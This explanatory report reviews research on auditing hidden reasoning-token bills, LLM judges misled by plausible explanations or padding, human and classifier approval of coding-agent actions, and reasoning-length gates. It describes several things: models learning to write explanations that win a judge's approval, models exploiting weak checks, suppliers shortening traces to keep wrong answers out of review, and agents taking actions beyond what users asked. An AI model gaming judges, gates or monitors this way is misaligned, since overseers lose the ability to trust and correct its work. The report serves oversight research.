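Requiring providers to publish the probability of each token would let customers object to unlikely ways of splitting the text. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest believable split is computationally hard in general. But a simple method could still find profitable ones. In their simulation with a small Llama model, a dishonest provider could overcharge by up to 11.2% when the model had a very free choice of tokens, and by 1.8% or 0.28% under tighter settings. Competition can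 strengthen the temptation to overcharge. A company that halves its price per token and doubles its reported token count earns as much per response as an honest rival while appearing cheaper.

Their remedy is to charge by the character. They show that if a price is the sum of prices for individual tokens, a provider has nothing to gain from splitting the text differently only when

price = Σ (number of times each character appears × price of that character).

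At an average of four characters per token, $10 per million tokens is equivalent to $2.50 per million characters. If providers charged by the character, "Damascus" would cost the same however they split it into tokens. Customers could check the charge for text they can see, but they can't count the characters in a hidden trace. Providers would also still have an incentive to make the model write more.

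### What an auditor can check

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit for hidden reasoning. The provider divides the trace into blocks and computes a numerical fingerprint for each token, using software that the auditor chooses. The provider then combines the fingerprints into a single code and gives it to the auditor, which commits the provider to one version of the trace. The auditor can then request a sample of fingerprints and check whether they belong to that version.

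This check can expose a token count that has no corresponding text, but a provider could add meaningless text and commit to that. CoIn therefore also tests whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the final answer. The audit detected the inflation 94.7% of the time on average when there were three fabricated tokens for every genuine one, but 40.1% of the time when fabricated tokens made up only 10%.

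Genuine reasoning can also look like padding. The relevance test wrongly rejected about 12% of genuine blocks, partly because real traces contain passages that don't contribute to the answer, such as abandoned approaches. The auditor can examine more blocks before reaching a verdict, but an honest provider that still fails has to show the original text to clear itself.

The audit takes little compute. Disclosure is a greater burden on the provider, since an honest provider had to reveal the fingerprints of about 38% of its blocks on average. When Sun and colleagues tried to reconstruct the hidden text from what the audit revealed, they recovered much of the meaning but little of the wording. The audit also requires the provider's cooperation. All of these tests used inflation that the researchers had added to DeepSeek-R1's traces, and none used bills from a commercial service.

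*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) describes another method that estimates how much hidden reasoning a question and its answer should have required and compares this with the amount billed. The method can detect only large discrepancies, because the same question can produce traces of very different lengths.

*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested these two audits and a third for visible text, and found that a dishonest provider could get past all three. In the worst case, the provider could raise the reported count by an average of 1,469% without detection, which would turn an honest $100 bill into one of about $1,569. Even when customers could read all the reasoning, the provider could overstate the count by about 51%. The audits share the weakness of relying on evidence from the company they are checking.

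Some changes make cheating harder. For example, when the auditor chose its test only after the provider had committed to a trace, the share of fabricated blocks that passed fell from 73% to at most 28%. Stronger remedies use evidence that the provider doesn't control. Secure hardware could count the tokens and sign a receipt, but a provider could feed it padded text unless the hardware also confirmed that the model had produced that text. A cryptographic proof could also confirm this, or a third party could run the request again. Hoque and colleagues discuss the stronger remedies but did not build them, and their cost at scale is unknown.

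Such a proof would show that the model had generated every token on the bill, but not that the tokens had helped. Hoque and colleagues exclude cases in which a model actually generated thousands of unnecessary tokens, because the bill is then accurate.

### Has anyone been overcharged?

Simulations show that providers could profit from inflating counts, but not that any provider does so. Two studies of real services come closer to showing actual inflation, though both examine third-party companies that resell access to models, and neither covers hidden reasoning.

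In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) used token counts and published prices to calculate what each request should have cost at ten such companies. Most charges matched, but one company's differed from the expected amount by 62.8% and another's by 7.6%. The first company's token counts were normal, so checking them would not have revealed the discrepancy in the charge.

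In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for services that secretly make a model write more. In their own experiments, such interference made responses more than ten times as long but lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points on average. The count on the bill would be correct, because the model did write the text.

One audit is meant to detect stretched responses from outside the service. It sends each question twice, once as it is and once with a request for a longer answer. The request should add a lot of text to a normal response but little to one that the service has already stretched. A question scores 1 if the response grows by no more than 60%, and 2 if it doesn't grow at all. The audit uses 20 questions, adds the three highest scores and flags a service if the total is at least 3. In tests on four models with public weights, it flagged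 services 85.1% of the time, averaged over services that stretched anywhere from none to all of their responses. False alarms averaged below 2%, but reached 7.3% for one model when it was instructed to be a helpful assistant.

The audit flagged 7 of 15 commercial services. Six of the seven scored 3, the lowest score that triggers a flag. All seven advertised GPT-5.4, its mini version or GPT-5.6 Luna, while the four services that offered GPT-4o mini all scored 0. This pattern could mean that the newer models respond less to a request for more text than the models the researchers used to set the 60% threshold. Running the audit on the same models bought directly from OpenAI would help settle the question. Chen and colleagues say the results don't prove deliberate manipulation.

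None of this is evidence that a large AI company has overbilled for hidden reasoning. If one did, its customers would pay too much, and it would take business from honest competitors because its price per token would look low. A spending limit would cap a customer's loss but wouldn't reveal the cause.

### Explanations and AI judges

Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers, in benchmarks and in training. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how explanations affect such judges. The researchers gave each of 14 models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked the model to rate the answer from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". They kept the answer the same and changed only what came with it. The table gives averages for 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones.

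| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning written with the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Explanations lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points. They lowered the rejection of right answers by nearly as much, so the judges became more lenient without clearly becoming better or worse at telling the two apart. Cai and colleagues separated these effects with two standard measures,

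d′ = z(W) − z(C) and c = ½[z(W) + z(C)],

where W and C are the shares of wrong and correct answers that the judge rejects, and z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means greater willingness to accept. Putting the table's averages for a plain justification into these formulas moves c from about −0.46 to −0.84, while d′ only changes from 0.54 to 0.61.

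Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, because the judges also accepted more right answers, which offset much of the harm from accepting more wrong ones. The number of wrong answers accepted matters more to someone who acts on whatever the judge accepts. On average, the judges accepted about 55 of the 96 wrong answers without explanations and about 67 with a plain justification.

An explanation had to support the particular answer to make the judges more lenient. A generic explanation that contained nothing about the question made them slightly stricter, and one borrowed from another question made them much stricter, so they weren't simply reacting to more text. Across 41 persuasion techniques, more persuasive wording did not correlate with a larger effect. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with an explanation, although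 Luna became more lenient on a separate set of questions.

A language model can write an ordinary justification for a wrong answer about as easily as for a right one, and both answers benefit from it about equally. The presence of an explanation therefore can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Padding, formatting and human readers

Padding alone influences some judges and not others. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had five models judge 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but no better. The score in the table is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

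| Judge | Preference for the padded answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Claude preferred the shorter answer by only six pairs, so the preference could be chance. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was a complete answer with the end cut off. All five judges chose the complete version in 88% to 100% of these pairs. GPT-4o and Claude could therefore resist padding without ignoring missing content. These are older models, and the results may not hold for the judges that companies use in late 2026.

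Reasoning may help a judge resist padding. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, had a language model make the worse of two answers wordier. A small Qwen3 judge scored 83.5 for consistency on these pairs with reasoning on and 73.9 with it off, though the comparison involves only this one model.

Formatting had an even larger effect than padding in Soumik's tests. Four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with headings and lists to plain prose with the same content. Two people who compared 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people are too few to represent readers in general, but the gap suggests that readability doesn't fully explain the judges' preference.

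People can also keep trusting elaborate writing after it has stopped being informative, as employers on Freelancer.com did to some extent with tailored cover letters. Those employers could at least see how each job turned out, whereas someone who accepts an answer they can't check may never find out that it was wrong.

When an explanation persuades a judge to approve a wrong answer, the developer may gain a better benchmark score or the seller a payment, while the person who relies on the answer bears the loss. If the judge is part of training, the model could also learn to write explanations that win its approval. Cai and colleagues tried warning judges to be cautious and having them solve the question first, but neither worked reliably. Hiding the explanation until the judge has reached a verdict would remove its influence, but in their tests, judges that saw no explanation also rejected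 nearly twice as many right answers as judges that saw one. The judge could instead check the explanation's claims, such as that a bar on a chart reaches 40, and count false ones against the answer.

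## An approval rule based on reasoning effort, worked through

Someone approving an AI agent's work can check the result, read the agent's explanation, or rely on a quicker sign of quality. Reasoning length is tempting because it is a single number that approvers can use without reading the reasoning. Whether a rule based on it would help depends on what approvers do now and how much more often the rule accepts right answers than wrong ones.

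### How people approve agents' actions

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can run commands and change files on a user's computer. In manual mode, the agent asks the user for approval before doing so. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users also reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they do read some of what it shows them.

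A controlled test gives better evidence. A research vendor replaced one prompt in each of 1,053 paid testers' coding sessions with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic was also making the case for a product that replaces manual approval.

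*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided whether to approve each action separately. Others first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". The share of overreaching actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower among participants who set rules than among those who didn't. The rule-setters chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through.

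Approvers do not always read the reasoning that could inform them. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. In the survey, 67.0% said they checked reasoning traces or logs, but 42.1% sometimes cut this short or skipped it because of time, fatigue or too much information. About a fifth approved requests by default. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce text faster than people can review it, and that relying on agents weakens the skills that review requires.

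Approval prompts can be uninformative even to people who read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to the incident in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

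Sending more actions to a person may not help either. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had three simulated reviewers, each a language model playing a role, sort 125 actions into safe, needing approval, or blocked. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the "cautious" one called 45 safe. Because the reviewers were simulated, the result only suggests how much human reviewers might disagree.

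Turan then simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and becomes less reliable with each one after that. When this reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the system sent only 64% of actions for review. Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue rather than measuring it. Anthropic's testers did get worse as their sessions went on, but they were far from perfect at the start.

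### Existing and proposed rules

As of December 2026, no AI company seems to have published an approval rule that requires a minimum amount of reasoning or rejects an action because its reasoning was too long. The closest rules in use are spending limits, which control cost without measuring quality. *Token Budgets* (2026) compares tools that cap an agent's bill or its number of model calls.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Anthropic's automated approver, a classifier that receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's own text, including its reasoning, or the results of its tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's text so that a plausible excuse can't sway the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, including the agent's text and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching actions that exceeded the user's instructions.

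*When Thinking Hurts* (Singal, 2026) tests a gate that does use the trace, on a small Qwen3 model that answers yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. The gate discards responses that don't commit to yes or no, then discards the longest fifth of the rest. The first step raises accuracy from 71.0% to 91.1%, and the second raises it to 93.8%. Judging by the published percentages, the second step throws out about 122 right answers to remove about 30 wrong ones. A version of the model that doesn't write a trace was right on 87.4% of the questions without a gate.

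*SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) proposes accepting an answer at once if its trace contains none of the model's usual hedging words, such as "maybe". Across seven models, 96.1% of these answers were right, but only a quarter of all answers qualified. A supplier could pass this test by deleting the hedging words from its traces.

Hedging may also be a proxy for length. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that a count of hedging expressions favoured the right answer in 81% of comparisons between a right and a wrong answer from one Qwen3 model. After Althoubi removed the effect of length, this fell to 47%, slightly worse than guessing.

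Another use of length is to stop a model before it finishes. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a simple version as a baseline for questions that have no proper answer. This baseline ends a trace once it is longer than nearly all those in a calibration set.

### What a length gate adds

A gate's value depends on how differently it treats right and wrong answers:

odds that an accepted answer is right = odds before the gate × P(accepted | right) / P(accepted | wrong).

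Odds of 4 mean four right answers for every wrong one. If the gate accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, the ratio of those rates is 1, and passing the gate doesn't change an answer's odds of being right.

Suppose an approval rule accepts the shortest 80% of a model's answers and sends the longest 20% to a reviewer. The results below are calculated from the accuracies by length in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, which are based on 450 answers per model.

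| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-30B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that pass | 311 of 359 (86.6%) | 296 of 365 (81.1%) |
| Wrong answers that pass | 49 of 91 (53.8%) | 64 of 85 (75.3%) |
| Ratio | 1.61 | 1.08 |
| Odds before and after the gate | 3.95 → 6.35 | 4.29 → 4.63 |
| Accuracy before and after the gate | 79.8% → 86.4% | 81.1% → 82.2% |

The gate helps with DeepSeek-R1. The 90 answers it sends to the reviewer include 42 wrong ones, whereas 90 answers picked at random would include about 18. With Qwen3, it finds 21 wrong answers, compared with 17 for random selection, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

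A different cut-off would suit Qwen3 better. Its longest answers are little cause for concern, but 87 of its 90 shortest were right. A gate that accepted only those 90 would be 96.7% accurate, though it would leave the other 360 to the reviewer. The same cut-off on DeepSeek-R1 would give 85.6%, slightly below the original gate's accuracy. An overseer therefore has to calibrate the gate for each model, using questions with known answers.

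The weak result for Qwen3 may not apply to the whole family. Althoubi tested two other sizes of Qwen3 on similar problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens, four times the limit used for the table. Right answers were shorter than wrong ones in at least 84% of comparisons. The rates estimated from the grouped data behind the table are only about 63% for Qwen3-30B-Thinking and 69% for DeepSeek-R1. The lower token limit may explain part of the gap.

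### When wrong answers change length

These calculations assume that nobody changes their behavior in response to the gate. Suppose a supplier learns the cut-off and shortens some of the long wrong answers to below it, while the right answers stay the same.

| Share of long wrong answers that become short enough to pass | Accuracy of accepted answers, DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy of accepted answers, Qwen3 |
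|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 82.2% |
| A quarter | 83.9% | 81.0% |
| Half | 81.6% | 79.9% |
| All | 77.4% | 77.7% |
| No gate | 79.8% | 81.1% |

The gate stops making accepted answers more reliable once about 30 of DeepSeek-R1's 42 long wrong answers pass it, or about 5 of Qwen3's 21. If more get through, accepted answers are less reliable than they would be without a gate, because the answers it holds back are mostly right.

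A supplier who can't tell which answers are wrong would have to shorten right and wrong ones alike. If half of all the long DeepSeek-R1 answers became short, accuracy would be 82.7%. If all of them did, the gate would accept everything and accuracy would return to 79.8%, the same as with no gate.

But suppliers have more reason to shorten the traces for answers they doubt. A competent reviewer would accept a right answer anyway but reject a wrong one, so suppliers gain more by keeping wrong answers out of review. They can shorten traces by choosing a lower effort setting, which also saves them money. This may not affect the answers much, because models can often answer correctly long before their traces end.

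### Four ways to use effort or replace it

An overseer could demand a minimum length, flag unusual lengths, fix the effort setting, or ignore effort and check the answer.

| Rule | Who controls the measure | What faking costs | If the rule enters training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum length for approval | The supplier, or the provider that reports the count | The price of the extra tokens, the same for right and wrong answers | The model learns to pad |
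| Flag on unusual length | The supplier, or the provider that reports the count | Usually nothing, since a shorter trace is cheaper | The flag acts as a length penalty |
| Effort setting fixed by the overseer | The overseer, if they run the model themselves | Nothing for a supplier who claims a high setting and uses a low one | The model has little to exploit, because every answer has the same setting |
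| Check of the answer | The overseer | The work of solving the task, or of finding a flaw in the check | The model learns to solve the task or to exploit the flaw |

Requiring a minimum length would lower accuracy even if no model gamed the rule. Refusing the shortest fifth of answers would reduce the accuracy of the rest from 79.8% to 78.3% for DeepSeek-R1, and from 81.1% to 77.2% for Qwen3. A minimum might help on some tasks. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) found that Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 0.50 in the shortest quarter of its traces to 0.58 in the longest. Singal also tested a model, InternVL3, that wrote a trace for only half of the picture questions. When it skipped the trace, 13.1% of its "yes" answers were wrong, compared with 6.0% when it wrote one. These percentages are based on only 40 errors. A model that learned it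 needed a trace for approval could also write an empty one.

A flag on unusual length works best if the supplier doesn't know about it and the developer keeps it out of training. It can cover very short traces as well as very long ones, since a very short trace may mean the model found a leaked answer, although early-answering tests such as TRACE check for that more directly. If the flag becomes part of the reward, the model will write less, and strong length penalties have made some influences on answers harder to detect.

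Fixing the effort setting changes the odds that an answer is right before it reaches the gate, but leaves the ratio at 1. The gain can still be large. On Humanity's First Exam, higher effort more than doubled GPT-6.2 Astra's odds of a right answer, but didn't change Gemini 4 Neon's. Higher effort has also made many models easier to monitor. An overseer who buys finished answers from a contractor can't confirm which setting was used without a record from the provider.

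Checking the answer can produce a much higher ratio. If a hypothetical set of software tests passed 95% of correct programs and 10% of faulty ones, the ratio would be 9.5, compared with 1.61 for the DeepSeek-R1 gate. Developers already use such checks to train models, and models have learned to exploit weak ones.

When no tests exist, one can solve the problem again, but a second attempt may repeat the first one's mistake. Althoubi ran the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, and compared pairs of wrong answers to the same problem. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the two wrong answers matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without. Reasoning raised the match rate in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks and two model sizes.

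Even so, agreement can be more useful than length. Suppose a model attempts 100 questions twice. Both attempts are right on 74 questions, only one is right on 12, and both are wrong on 14. If half of the 14 wrong pairs match, a rule that accepts matching answers accepts 81, of which 74 (91%) are right. The other 19 go to the reviewer, about as many as under the length gate. This rule requires a second full attempt at every question.

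For agents' actions, the advantage of a direct check is greater because dangerous actions are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and a length gate flags dangerous actions as often as it flagged DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers and harmless actions as often as it flagged the right ones. The reviewer would see about 290 harmless actions for each dangerous one. Anthropic reports that its classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had exceeded the user's instructions. With a classifier that had those error rates, the reviewer would see about five harmless actions for each dangerous one. The miss rate is a rough estimate because it comes from 52 cases, but no plausible error in it would eliminate the difference between the two methods.

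### Where a length flag could earn its place

A length flag takes almost no effort to compute, is available as soon as the model finishes, and can be applied even to questions whose answers nobody can check. On open-ended mathematics, Althoubi found that right answers were shorter than wrong ones in 76% to 97% of comparisons, depending on the model and benchmark. On multiple-choice questions, the range was 52% to 80%.

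The flag is less dependable on unfamiliar material, where an overseer would most want it. For all eight model configurations Althoubi tested, length was a worse guide on the other four benchmarks than on MATH-500, by 8 to 22 percentage points. When Singal applied the cut-off from the picture questions to a harder set, the gate accepted 23% of the answers, down from 63% on the picture questions. *U-Space* (2026) also reports that the lengths of right and wrong answers overlap too much for length to show whether an individual answer is right.

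Other signals that take little compute may do better. Pandey and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence favoured the right answer in about 75% of comparisons, and length in about 70%. For agents on long tasks, *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that confidence stated at the final step distinguished success from failure in 85% of comparisons on average. But a model can state high confidence as easily as it can write a long trace, so this signal would also need protection against inflation by suppliers or training.

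The case for a length flag is strongest when an overseer runs the model, has calibrated the flag on similar questions, and uses it only to decide what to review first. With the DeepSeek-R1 answers, the overseer could review 90 of the 450 and see 42 of the 91 wrong ones. They would still have to recognise the mistakes, and if they caught only 13.6% of them, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, they would stop about six.
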